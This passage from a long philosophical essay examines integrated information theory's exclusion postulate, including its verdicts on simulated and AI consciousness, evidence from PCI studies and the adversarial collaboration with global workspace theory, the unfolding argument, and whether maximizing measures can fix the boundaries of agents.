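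Albantakis argues that more sophisticated machines will not settle the dispute, and that the better theory is the one that explains more about experience in healthy adults. She also rejects adding arbitrary requirements, such as a minimum size or a biological body, merely to avoid attributing consciousness to simple systems. This standard is fair, but IIT's own rules for units must meet it too, and much of the verdict about computers depends on those rules.

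### Which units count

Suppose four memory cells in the 117-unit computer store the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and an observer looks at them only at the end of each simulated step. If an experimenter changes one cell, the others then change as the units of PQRS would. At this coarser grain, the computer seems to contain a four-unit system with the same transition probabilities as PQRS, and therefore the same φs.

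IIT's ban on macro units sharing background units blocks this move, because the computer updates all four cells with the same processor. Each cell would also have to pass the irreducibility test for macro units. Marshall and colleagues justify that test by saying that something with intrinsic, irreducible causal power should not have components that lack it. This principle is open to doubt, because wholes often have properties their parts lack.

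The same test could undermine the positive verdicts. Signals in the transistors of an ordinary electronic gate run mostly from input to output, so the gate may have almost no φs as a system. If it fails as a macro unit, then neither PQRS nor Aaronson's grid would be conscious when built from such gates, at least not in the way the diagrams suggest. Barrett and colleagues note an implicit assumption in the toy models that their units have no smaller parts.

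Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object that IIT starts from units of hardware and settles on a single grain. They share its view that consciousness must depend on how a system is organized rather than on how an observer interprets it, but they think the relevant organization could be computational. They accept that a simulated storm does not make the computer wet, but they argue that this comparison does not show that a simulated brain lacks consciousness. To show that, a critic must identify the structure the simulation is missing.

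Their test for whether a machine has the right structure is whether it responds to interventions as the original does, inside as well as at its outputs. They illustrate it with a system of two variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the value of y, while y takes the exclusive-or of x and u. Three machines can produce the same outputs:

- A machine with two registers, one for x and one for y, passes the test. Changing a register has the same later effects as changing the variable.
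- An "unfolded" machine, with separate gates for each time step, fails. No single component plays the role of y throughout, so an experimenter cannot hold y fixed by holding one component fixed.
- A lookup table that stores the correct output for every history of inputs also fails, because nothing in it corresponds to x or y.

Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organization, any machine that shares a brain's organization shares its consciousness, even if people call the machine a simulation. They do not claim that today's computers have such an organization, and their mathematics covers only finite, deterministic systems.

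IIT's supporters can meet the demand to name the structure missing from the computer that simulates PQRS. It is the direct, irreducible influence of four separate units on one another. But Kanai and Ma allow the registers to be ordinary memory cells controlled by a clock, so the computer's four cells would appear to pass their test. The disagreement is therefore about whether influence that passes through a shared processor counts as the cells' own. IIT's answer follows from its ban on counting the same causal power twice, and critics of exclusion already dispute that ban.

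Kanai and Ma's approach can establish that two systems share an organization at a given grain and with given boundaries, but it has no rule for choosing the grain or the boundaries. If a brain has the right organization, the same brain without one neuron may have it too, in which case the boundary problem remains unsolved.

### The debate in late 2026

In their September report, Chandaria and colleagues try to organize such disagreements by which of five levels of description matters for consciousness: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, or the organism's interaction with its environment. They place IIT at the third level and call it functionalist in a broad sense, because it implies that any material with the right causal structure would be conscious. Two systems with the same causal structure must perform the same computation, but the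 reverse does not hold.

Their classification also shows a limit of the PQRS example. The computer and PQRS produce the same outputs, but by different algorithms. Many computational functionalists think the algorithm matters, so they could agree that the computer lacks whatever experience PQRS has. To disagree with these functionalists, IIT's supporters need an example in which the computer follows the same algorithm as the system it simulates. They would expect that computer to lack the system's experience too, because its hardware would still have the wrong causal structure.

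In the report, Chandaria and colleagues combine the levels in a statistical model. For current language models, its illustrative probabilities of consciousness range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads the evidence and weights each level. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the results are to assumptions and is not a measurement. Shanahan and the neuroscientist Anil Seth both co-wrote the report, and Seth took a firmer position a month later.

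Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) concluded in an October *Nature* essay, *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is. They want researchers to adopt this as their default position. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default*, describes their three arguments, which are that intelligence and consciousness are different, that there are good reasons to doubt that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and that some theories make consciousness depend on the physical substrate.

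IIT supports this conclusion only in part. It gives a reason to deny consciousness to AI on conventional chips, but not to all silicon systems, since a silicon brain with the right wiring would qualify as conscious. Seth's reason is different, because he ties consciousness to the way living bodies regulate themselves. People who hold these two views can therefore agree about today's machines while disagreeing about a neuromorphic one.

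Fleming, a cognitive neuroscientist, replied in December. He accepts that fluent language can lead people to see minds in chatbots, but he objects to the first argument. The essay defines intelligence as performing functions, so anything researchers can measure in an AI system counts as intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. In his view, this rules out conscious AI by definition. Research on humans has made progress by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, and has linked consciousness to functions such as metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. He argues that experiments should determine whether such functions need biology.

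Fleming does not discuss IIT, but his complaint applies to it in part, because nothing a computer did could change the theory's verdict on it. IIT's supporters can answer that the verdict is not true by definition, since it comes from a theory they test on people. The verdict is then only as secure as those tests. Fleming also predicts that classifying people, animals and machines as "conscious" or "not conscious" will not settle how to treat them. The exclusion postulate requires such a classification, because at any moment a set of units either is a complex or is not.

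## What has been tested, and the dispute over scientific standing

IIT's claims about grids and computers are extrapolations from people. According to Albantakis, researchers can check a theory of consciousness only on people. Such checks have given some support to the idea that consciousness accompanies integration, but a result can support that idea without being evidence for or against exclusion.

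### The perturbational complexity index

The best-known evidence comes from the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how the brain responds to a magnetic pulse. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues, including Tononi, developed it to detect consciousness in patients who cannot speak or move (*A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, 2013).

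A coil held against the head sends a brief magnetic pulse through the skull and makes the neurons beneath it fire. Scalp electrodes record the brain's electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. Researchers repeat the pulse at least 100 times, average the recordings and estimate where in the cortex the currents arose. They then make a table with a row for each location and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse produced significant activity and 0 elsewhere, and compress it much as a computer compresses a file. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is the compressed length divided by the length expected for a random table with the same share of 1s.

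The score is low if the pulse affects only a small area, and also if many areas respond in the same way, because a repetitive table compresses well. One volunteer had a PCI of 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a short local response, with a score of 0.21, and a stronger pulse produced a large but uniform wave, with a score of 0.23.

Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 52 people in 208 sessions:

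| Condition | People | Range of PCI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake and healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.24 |
| Midazolam sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 | 0.28 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 | 0.23 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Recovered communication after a minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
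| Locked-in syndrome (aware but almost completely paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

No healthy person's waking score overlapped with any score in sleep or anaesthesia. One volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking, so the index does not simply track whether someone responds to the outside world. The patient groups were small, but later work has produced similar results. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found that the index detected minimal consciousness with a sensitivity of 92%, compared with 94.7% in an earlier study. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, report 91.9% for a faster version. They also warn that a pulse aimed at badly damaged cortex may produce no response.

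Barrett and colleagues think these results support IIT's information and integration axioms. They add that the results fit weaker versions of the theory equally well, and arguably global workspace theory too.

The PCI doesn't test exclusion, because it gives one number for the whole cortex and doesn't compare overlapping sets. The sleep scores don't support exclusion indirectly either. They are well above zero, and exclusion lets IIT's supporters treat a sleeping brain as unconscious even if it keeps some integrated information. But the PCI is only a proxy, so a positive score doesn't establish a positive φs or show whether any smaller set now has a higher φs than the whole.

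The sedation results are just as indecisive. In six volunteers given propofol, the average PCI was 0.39 under light sedation and 0.23 under full anaesthesia. Exclusion implies that a complex losing integration should at some point break up suddenly. Measurements at three levels of sedation are too few to reveal a jump, and the index could decline gradually even if the set with the highest φs changed suddenly.

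### Weak and strong versions of the theory

In 2022 Pedro Mediano and colleagues proposed separating a weak form of IIT from a strong one. Barrett and colleagues describe weak IIT as the search for measures of integration and information that help explain consciousness in particular circumstances, such as how it differs between sleep and waking. They describe strong IIT as the claim that every experience, in any physical system, is identical to the quantities defined by the theory's mathematics.

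Exclusion is part of strong IIT, which Albantakis describes as identifying experiences with the cause–effect structures of "maximally irreducible substrates". A substrate is maximally irreducible only if no overlapping set has a higher φs. Weak IIT does not need such a rule. For example, a doctor who compares a patient's brain on two different days has already chosen the system to study. Whether the same brain without one neuron would also count as conscious does not affect the comparison.

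The PCI results are therefore evidence for weak IIT. They support strong IIT only to the extent that it explains them better than weak IIT does, and the scores do not imply that experience is identical to causal structure.

### The contest with global workspace theory

A more demanding test came from an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of IIT and global neuronal workspace theory agreed in advance on an experiment and on what would count against each theory. IIT's supporters expect the main complex to lie in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the head. Workspace theorists emphasize the prefrontal cortex, at the front, and expect a sudden amplification of activity, called ignition, when information enters the workspace.

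In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported results from 256 participants. Functional MRI showed where brain activity occurred in 120 of them, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head, tracked its timing in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data.

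The participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to watch for particular targets, such as one face and one object, so in each block some categories were relevant to the task and others were not. This helped the researchers to separate activity linked to seeing an image from activity linked to doing something about it. The researchers had registered three pairs of predictions:

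| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what the person sees? | Mostly in posterior cortex, with prefrontal cortex adding nothing. This held. | In prefrontal cortex as well. This held for an image's category but mostly failed for its orientation. |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Posterior activity lasts as long as the image. This passed the agreed test, although information about orientation faded early. | Prefrontal cortex ignites when the image appears and again when it disappears. Only the response to its appearance occurred as predicted. |
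| Which areas synchronize? | Areas selective for faces or objects stay synchronized with early visual areas. This failed, because the synchrony was brief. | The same selective areas briefly synchronize with prefrontal cortex. This failed on the agreed measure, but an exploratory measure supported it. |

The neutral team considered the lack of lasting synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT, because under the theory a network's connectivity partly determines experience. The most serious problem for workspace theory was the missing response when an image disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern of one burst when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

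Supporters of each theory published their own interpretations alongside the neutral team's, and both sides can offer some defence against the results. IIT's supporters can point out that only 12 of the implanted electrodes lay in early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so these electrodes could easily have missed lasting synchrony. The neutral team accepted that poor coverage might explain the failure to find it, but noted that the study combined several methods to reduce this risk. Workspace theorists can appeal to the exploratory measure and to the finding that prefrontal activity revealed an image's category even when the category was irrelevant to the task. They can less easily blame the missing second burst on weak data, since the same region responded strongly when images appeared.

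*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an outside assessment, concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact. It also stresses that rival theories share some of the predictions. Several, for example, also predict that posterior activity will reveal what a person sees.

The experiment tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theory's supporters could change the location and keep the mathematics. Nobody had calculated which set of neurons has the highest φs, and IIT's supporters chose the posterior cortex on theoretical and anatomical grounds. Even if all of IIT's predictions had been confirmed, the experiment would not have shown that a maximum of φs determines the boundary.

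The prefrontal cortex result comes closest to testing a claim about a boundary. If this region lies outside the complex, it should contribute nothing to what the person sees, and adding its signals did not help a computer identify the image. But IIT's supporters had agreed beforehand that this prediction was not critical, because it concerns information available to an outside observer. Workspace theorists could also accept the result, since a region can broadcast information without adding any. And even if the prefrontal cortex lies outside the person's complex, a larger set that includes it might have an experience of its own.

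### What a test of exclusion would need

None of the evidence usually cited for IIT tests exclusion. For a test, IIT with exclusion and IIT without it would have to predict different observations. The two versions assign the same φs to every set of neurons and predict the same behaviour from the whole person. They differ only over whether the sets that exclusion rules out have experiences, and those sets have no separate way to report any.

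Split-brain patients seem to offer a way around this, because their hemispheres can respond separately. Suppose doctors could block the connections between a patient's hemispheres step by step, and the patient's responses split abruptly at some point, in line with the sudden division that Tononi and Koch predict. This would be a striking success for IIT's supporters, but someone who accepts overlapping minds could say that each hemisphere had been conscious all along and began to respond separately when it stopped receiving the other's signals. Dissociative disorders, in which people seem to have separate streams of awareness, raise the same difficulty.

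Other predictions of strong IIT are easier to test. According to Albantakis, neurons that stay silent may contribute to an experience if they have working connections, and an experiment on this is under way. IIT also implies that changing the connections within the main complex should change experience even if activity stays the same. These predictions are risky because many theories tie consciousness to activity alone. They are still hard to test cleanly, because a person can report a changed experience only if activity changes somewhere in the brain. Confirming them would show that causal power matters, but it would not support exclusion in particular, because a version of IIT without exclusion makes the same predictions.

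*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to compare the two theories in non-human primates and mice. Researchers can record and manipulate neurons more precisely in animals than in humans. That could help to locate a complex, but the excluded sets would still have no way to report any experience.

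### The unfolding argument

Some critics think that no experiment could support strong IIT. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, direct their argument at all theories that make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact, whatever the system does. It has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of their experiences.
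2. For any recurrent network, meaning one with feedback loops, there is a feedforward network with the same input–output behaviour, and vice versa.
3. If two systems have the same input–output behaviour, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what they are trying to discover.

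A small example shows how a feedforward network can replace a recurrent one. Suppose a unit turns on when it receives a signal and then keeps itself on through a feedback loop, so its state records whether a signal has ever arrived. For a run of three steps, a circuit without loops can do the same job. It passes each input along a chain of delay units, and its output turns on if any of the last three inputs was a signal. A longer run needs a longer chain. The looped unit acts on itself and can have a positive φs, while the chain has a φs of zero.

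Doerig and colleagues compare two robots that behave identically, one with feedback and one without. IIT implies that only the robot with feedback could be conscious. If researchers judge by behaviour and reports, they have the same evidence of consciousness for both robots, so the robot without feedback refutes the theory. If IIT's supporters insist that this robot is unconscious, their only reason is the theory itself, which makes their reasoning circular. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories of this kind are either false or unscientific.

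In their view, stimulating the brain directly does not avoid the problem, because a magnetic pulse is just another input. They also deny that finding more integration in waking people than in sleeping ones supports IIT, since a feedforward network could reproduce the behaviour of both. Hanson and Walker restate the problem in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020). They argue that nobody can test the theory's predictions directly if the process that supposedly generates consciousness has no fixed connection with behaviour.

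### Replies to the unfolding argument

IIT's supporters accept that such networks are possible. Tononi and Koch had already written in 2014 that a feedforward system might match human behaviour within a time limit and pass for a person, yet be a "perfect" zombie. But supporters reject the idea that researchers must ignore a system's internal structure. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes one such reply, whose authors think that knowledge of a person's internal structure can count when comparing the person with an unknown system. They also accuse Doerig and colleagues of assuming functionalism, and would add "except for consciousness" to the claim that the two systems are indistinguishable.

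This reply removes the circularity if researchers can first establish in people that experience depends on causal structure. They could then apply that finding to the robots, much as geologists use what they know about accessible rocks to interpret signals from deep inside the Earth. But structure and function usually change together in people. During deep sleep, for example, the cortex loses integration and also stops doing much of what it does in waking life. Researchers cannot tell from such evidence which change removes the experience.

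The fourth premise may also rule out too much. Global workspace theory makes consciousness depend on broadcasting inside the brain, but a huge lookup table could produce the same outputs without broadcasting. If applied strictly, the argument would count against almost every theory that refers to internal processes. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that the disagreement is partly about how finely to describe a function. Doerig and colleagues consider only inputs and outputs, but a functionalist who includes internal organization in a system's function could accept much of IIT, since IIT does not tie experience to a particular material.

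Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that IIT's supporters cannot answer that argument by appealing to their own experience. If consciousness is separate from everything measurable, they argue, it has no influence on what people say about it, so their reports are unreliable. But IIT's axioms depend on such reports, so accepting the theory would undermine its axioms.

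This conclusion is too strong. Human reports could be reliable because of how human brains work, even if a different machine could produce the same words without any experience. A photograph of a tree is evidence of a tree, even though a painter could make an identical picture. Tononi and Koch similarly regard behaviour as a good first guide to consciousness in evolved organisms. This still doesn't explain why people's reports are so often right, which is the question raised by the neuron-replacement case.

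A similar argument against exclusion needs only one system. In the unfolding argument, a researcher can open the two robots and find different wiring. But someone who accepts exclusion and someone who accepts overlapping minds could examine the same brain, agree on all its wiring and on the φs of every set, and still disagree about how many subjects it contains. Allowing researchers to look inside is therefore enough to answer Doerig and colleagues' fourth premise, but it does not make exclusion testable.

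### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, after publicity about the adversarial collaboration's early results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected that the theory could count inactive grids of logic gates, human fetuses at very early stages, brain organoids and, on some interpretations, even plants as conscious (quoted in Mind Matters, *Leading Consciousness Theory Slammed as “Pseudoscience.” Huh?*, 2023). They also criticized tests of "hand-picked auxiliary components" that other theories share. The New York Times (2025) reports that the critics wanted to protect the public from misinformation and thought the collaboration had not tested the theory's fundamental claims. Ferrante and colleagues largely agreed with them on the last point, having chosen to test proposed brain locations because the mathematical core was so difficult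 to test.

Two years later, many of the critics developed their case in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience*. They accept that a scientific theory may make predictions nobody can test yet, but say its core claims must be testable in principle. They argue that IIT's are not, because calculating Φ for a brain would mean considering every component at every scale. They also compare the consciousness that IIT attributes to an inactive grid to a soul, since neither has observable consequences. They regard IIT-inspired research on brain complexity as plainly scientific, but deny that it tests the theory's core.

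The argument about calculation shows only that Φ is impractical to compute. A better question is whether φs is defined for real brains at all. The comparison with souls is stronger, and it applies directly to exclusion, because denying that an overlapping set has experience has no observable consequences either.

Klincewicz and colleagues also worry that if politicians or doctors treated "Φ = consciousness" as established science, it could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients, insects and artificial intelligence. This is a good reason for caution in public statements, but a claim's potential influence has no bearing on whether it is scientific.

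Tononi and colleagues replied in the same journal that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact", The New York Times reports. Albantakis defends a broader criterion than direct testability, the standard of good explanation that IIT's supporters use to get from axioms to postulates. On this view, if IIT meets that standard in humans, researchers can extend it to cases they cannot test directly, so the claim about inactive grids would not need its own test.

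IIT's supporters prefer to judge claims that cannot be tested directly by the theory's success elsewhere, but even by that standard, the tests IIT has passed lend little support to exclusion. One could remove the postulate and still expect the same PCI scores, the same results in the adversarial collaboration and the same effects of silent neurons. By contrast, physicists make claims about the interior of a black hole, from which nobody can report, because general relativity has passed many tests elsewhere. They cannot simply drop those claims, since the equations that describe the interior also produce the successful predictions.

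In a third response, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth critically examined the charge of pseudoscience and looked for constructive lessons in the dispute. Seth also co-wrote the review by Barrett and colleagues, which judges the theory partly by the research it has inspired. The reviewers criticise IIT's mathematics but find it hard to imagine that anyone would have developed the PCI without some version of the theory. By this standard, IIT can be a productive scientific programme even though its strong form remains unconfirmed. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* is less favourable, noting that no prediction specific to the theory has yet proved true.

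If scientific claims must be directly testable, neither exclusion nor its rivals currently qualify. The view that every set with a positive φs is conscious also makes claims about subjects who cannot report separately. A workspace theorist who counts only the largest workspace has the same problem, because no experiment has shown that a slightly smaller one lacks experience. Critics who reject exclusion as untestable must therefore either leave the boundary problem unanswered or choose an answer on philosophical grounds, as IIT's supporters do.

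## Whether a maximizing rule could fix the boundary of an agent

The exclusion postulate is about subjects of experience, but a rule of the same form might also determine where an agent ends and its environment begins. An agent's boundary need not match a subject's, because acting is different from feeling. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, a definition that does not mention experience. A thermostat steers a room towards a set temperature, presumably without feeling anything, while a person dreaming in REM sleep has vivid experiences and does almost nothing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes an agent as any physical thing that we wish to view in terms of what it perceives and does, whether or not it thinks.

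Even when one person is both a subject and an agent, the subject's boundary may differ from the agent's. IIT's proponents expect the subject's boundary to lie somewhere inside the brain, but the agent who picks an apple seems to include the arm, and perhaps more. Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.

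### What a maximizing rule requires

In general form, IIT's rule has four steps:

1. Describe the world as a set of variables.
2. Choose a measure and calculate it for every group of variables.
3. Keep the group with the highest score and discard every group that overlaps it.
4. Repeat the search among the variables that remain.

Researchers have proposed similar searches for agents. *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) uses a "cluster index" based on Tononi's early work to find which members of a network make up a larger "super-agent". *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) suggests searching over timescales and ways of dividing the world for systems with a lot of semantic information. Semantic information is roughly information about a system's surroundings that helps the system keep existing.

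A maximizing rule can give agents an observer-independent boundary only if its variables and measure do not depend on the investigator's interests. A single candidate must have the highest score, so ties and undefined values would cause the same trouble as they do for φs. No agent can be part of another, and the boundary must stay reasonably stable while the agent pursues its goal. The measure must also be high for things that act towards goals and low for things that do not, or the rule will find the boundary of something other than an agent.

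### Two coins and a noisy copy

An example shows how much depends on the measure and the variables. Let A and B be fair coins that always land the same way up, and C a copy of A that is wrong 10% of the time. An investigator has a long record of tosses and wants to know which of the three belong together.

One possible measure is total correlation, the sum of the variables' separate uncertainties minus their joint uncertainty. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A and B together also have 1 bit, because seeing one reveals the other, so their total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. C has 1 bit on its own but only 0.47 bits once A is known. All three together therefore have 1.47 bits, and their total correlation is 3 − 1.47 = 1.53 bits.

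Another measure is closer to φs. The investigator divides a group in two in every possible way, calculates how many bits of information each part carries about the other (their mutual information), and keeps the lowest result. AB can be divided in only one way, which gives 1 bit. In ABC, separating C from A and B gives only 0.53 bits.

| Group | Total correlation (bits) | Mutual information across the weakest cut (bits) |
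|---|---|---|
| AB | 1 | 1 |
| AC or BC | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| ABC | 1.53 | 0.53 |
| Winner | ABC | AB |

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Total correlation measures how much structure a group has altogether. It can never fall when a variable joins the group, so maximizing it favours large groups. The weakest cut measures how hard a group is to break up, which is arguably closer to what people mean by a whole.

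Suppose the investigator therefore settles on the weakest cut, but describes the coins differently. Let U be A xor B, which is 0 when A and B match and 1 when they differ, and let V be B. This keeps all the information, because U and V determine A and B. But A and B always match, so U is always 0 and shares no information with any other variable. Every group that contains U therefore scores zero. V and C still score 0.53, so the rule now groups B, renamed V, with C instead of A.

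### How far interventions and rules for units help

IIT relies on interventions rather than recorded frequencies, which solves part of the problem. Suppose a hidden device sets both coins. If an experimenter turns A over, B doesn't change, so the pair has a φs of zero. If each coin instead copies the other at every step, turning A over changes B, and the pair can be a complex. A snapshot of many such pairs would look the same in both cases, but interventions distinguish the two cases. They also exclude C, which copies A but sends nothing back, because a one-way cut can separate C without making any difference.

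Interventions also make U variable again, because an experimenter can set the coins to differ. But the choice of description can still change the number of complexes, even when the physical process is the same. If each coin perfectly copies the other, the 2023 formulas give the pair AB a φs of 2 and make it a complex. In terms of U and V, U always keeps its value, and V becomes U xor V. V therefore never influences U, so the pair UV has a φs of zero, and U and V are two separate complexes with a φs of 1 each.

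We can't conclude that A and B are the real units just because changing V without changing U means turning over both coins. Someone who started with U and V could make the same complaint about B, since turning over B alone changes both U and V.

IIT's rule for macro units forbids two units from sharing constituents. U and V both depend on B, so nobody who starts with A and B can switch to U and V, but the rule does not determine which pair to start with. The theory's assumption that units cannot affect one another within a single step gives a better answer. If each coin sometimes makes a copying error, independently of the other, an error in B changes U and V together, so U and V violate the assumption while A and B satisfy it. Even a little noise therefore rules out U and V. Without noise, the 2026 revision gives both descriptions a φs of zero, so the conflict also disappears.

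This is a better defence than a measure based only on correlations can offer. But it works at the level of the smallest units, and researchers who study agents usually start with much coarser variables, such as a firm's price or a robot's position. Someone has to choose these variables, and the rule for macro units would reject many of them.

### Cells, people and firms

Agents seem to contain other agents. A white blood cell hunts bacteria, the person it belongs to pursues a career, and the firm that employs the person pursues profit. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a firm as an ordinary example of an agent. The firm sets a price to maximize profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

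A ban on overlap would allow at most one agent in this nest. If a person's brain has a higher score than the firm, the firm is not an agent, although its prices can still be explained and predicted from its goal. If the firm became more integrated and scored higher than its employees, they would all stop being agents, even if each of them still made their own everyday choices.

The arguments for banning overlap among subjects do not apply to agents. Mørch's argument depends on the idea that a complete subject cannot be unified with any experience outside it, but goals do not seem to be limited in a similar way. An employee who signs a contract can act for the firm and for a bonus with the same signature. It would be a mistake to add the firm's contribution to the employee's as if there were two signatures, but both can still be agents.

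Biologists also have reasons to accept nesting. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) proposes that individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once. It gives the example of ant colonies, in which most workers never reproduce but the colony as a whole adapts to its environment.

A weaker maximizing rule could allow agents to contain other agents. It would keep every group whose score falls when any single part is added or removed, without comparing the group with much larger or smaller ones. A cell, a person and a firm could then all qualify, much as IIT's proponents treat the body as a relative maximum. Their boundaries would be as independent of observers as those of complexes. The rule would not settle whether the person or the firm signed a contract, but perhaps that question has no single answer.

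### Evolved animats

Simulated creatures called animats provide some evidence about whether integrated information corresponds to agency. In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) gave each animat a brain of eight on/off units: two sensors, four hidden units and two motors. Blocks fell diagonally, one at a time, and the animat had to move left or right to catch some sizes and avoid others. A sensor detected only whether a block was directly above it.

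The animats' brains began without connections and evolved for 60,000 generations in populations of 100. Animats that handled more of their 128 blocks correctly were more likely to leave descendants. Albantakis and colleagues ran this process 50 times for each of four tasks and followed one line of descent in each run. They calculated Φ with IIT 3.0.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Runs ending with a perfect score | Average rank correlation between Φ and score |
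|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 13 (6 with a complex, 7 without) | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 22 (16 with, 6 without) | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | None | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | None | 0.50 |

Task 1 needs the least memory, because only the larger block can cover both sensors at once. In Task 4, an animat has to combine information from at least three time steps. Integration became more useful as the need for memory grew. All eight Task 4 animats that scored above 90% had a complex, and the best animat without one scored 89.8%. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one sensor in Task 1, which forced the animats to rely more on memory, more integrated brains evolved in that task too.

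The results support a link between integration and skilled behaviour, but they also show that a system can behave skilfully without integration. Seven animats had a perfect score in Task 1 with a Φ of zero. They all evolved the same wiring, in which two hidden units each store information by feeding back to themselves but do not form a loop with each other. These animats followed the blocks and told the sizes apart, yet they contain no whole under a rule that selects the highest Φ. IIT 4.0 allows single units to be complexes, so each of the two hidden units might count as one, but neither would be the animat.

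Albantakis and colleagues add that a brain with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of the tasks if it had enough units and time. They say integration is an advantage partly because an integrated brain can perform more functions with the same number of units. If so, Φ indicates how compactly an animat's brain performs its functions, and an animat that needed more units to behave identically would be no less of an agent.

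The boundaries were not stable either. In the best Task 4 animat, the complex had three hidden units in some states and two in others, so it could gain or lose a unit while the animat was still dealing with the same block. A similar problem arises with people. IIT's proponents expect a person's complex to break up in dreamless sleep, but someone who makes a promise in the evening still has to keep it the next day. So an agent that lasts overnight needs some other principle of continuity.

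Other experiments connect integration with learning. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) cites follow-up work in which an animat's Φ varied with how surprising its sensory input was. In neurons grown in a dish, Φ had a correlation of 0.879 with Bayesian surprise, which measures how much new data changes a model's probability estimates. These findings make it more plausible that Φ is related to adaptive behaviour. But the experimenters had already chosen which network to measure, so the correlation does not show where the network's boundary lies.

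### An agent without its sensors and motors

Six years later, IIT's developers used the best Task 4 animat to ask how an agent's borders could be defined. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) built a version of it from 72 units, nearly all simple logic gates. They grouped the gates into "black boxes", so that four steps of the gates inside a box corresponded to one step of the original unit. The three hidden units, made up of 43 gates, formed a maximum of Φ. Φ was higher when they analysed the three boxes as units than when they analysed the 43 gates, which gave a value of only 0.032.

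Adding a sensor or a motor to this core reduces Φ to zero, because the sensors only send signals to the core and the motors only receive them. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors "technically form part of the environment". The agent would then be three hidden units that never detect a block or move towards one by themselves. Unlike the animat's sensors and motors, a human hand both sends signals to the brain and receives them, so one-way connections would not automatically exclude it. IIT's proponents still expect the person's complex to leave it out.

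A boundary around the hidden core may be the right one for what controls the behaviour, but it is a poor fit for the agent in Abel and colleagues' sense, because the core can steer outcomes only through sensors and motors. If someone replaced the motors with ones that moved the wrong way, the same core would miss the blocks it used to catch.

Albantakis and colleagues could not compare every smaller group of gates or every grain, and they allow that some may have a higher Φ. They accept this because they are studying autonomy, for which they use the borders of a maximum without showing that it is the highest. They reserve the global maximum for consciousness. So in their study of agents, IIT's developers relied on something close to the weaker rule, which allows overlapping maxima to coexist.

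Their black boxes might also fail the irreducibility test for macro units that IIT's developers later adopted. The gates inside the three core boxes have no loops among themselves, so each box has no integrated information when considered as a system of gates. The agent's boundary may therefore depend on which version of the theory an investigator uses.

### Measures of persistence

Krakauer and colleagues use a quantity other than integration. They think of an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. If Sₙ is the state of a system at one step and Eₙ is the state of its environment, two of their scores are

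A\* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

A = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ)

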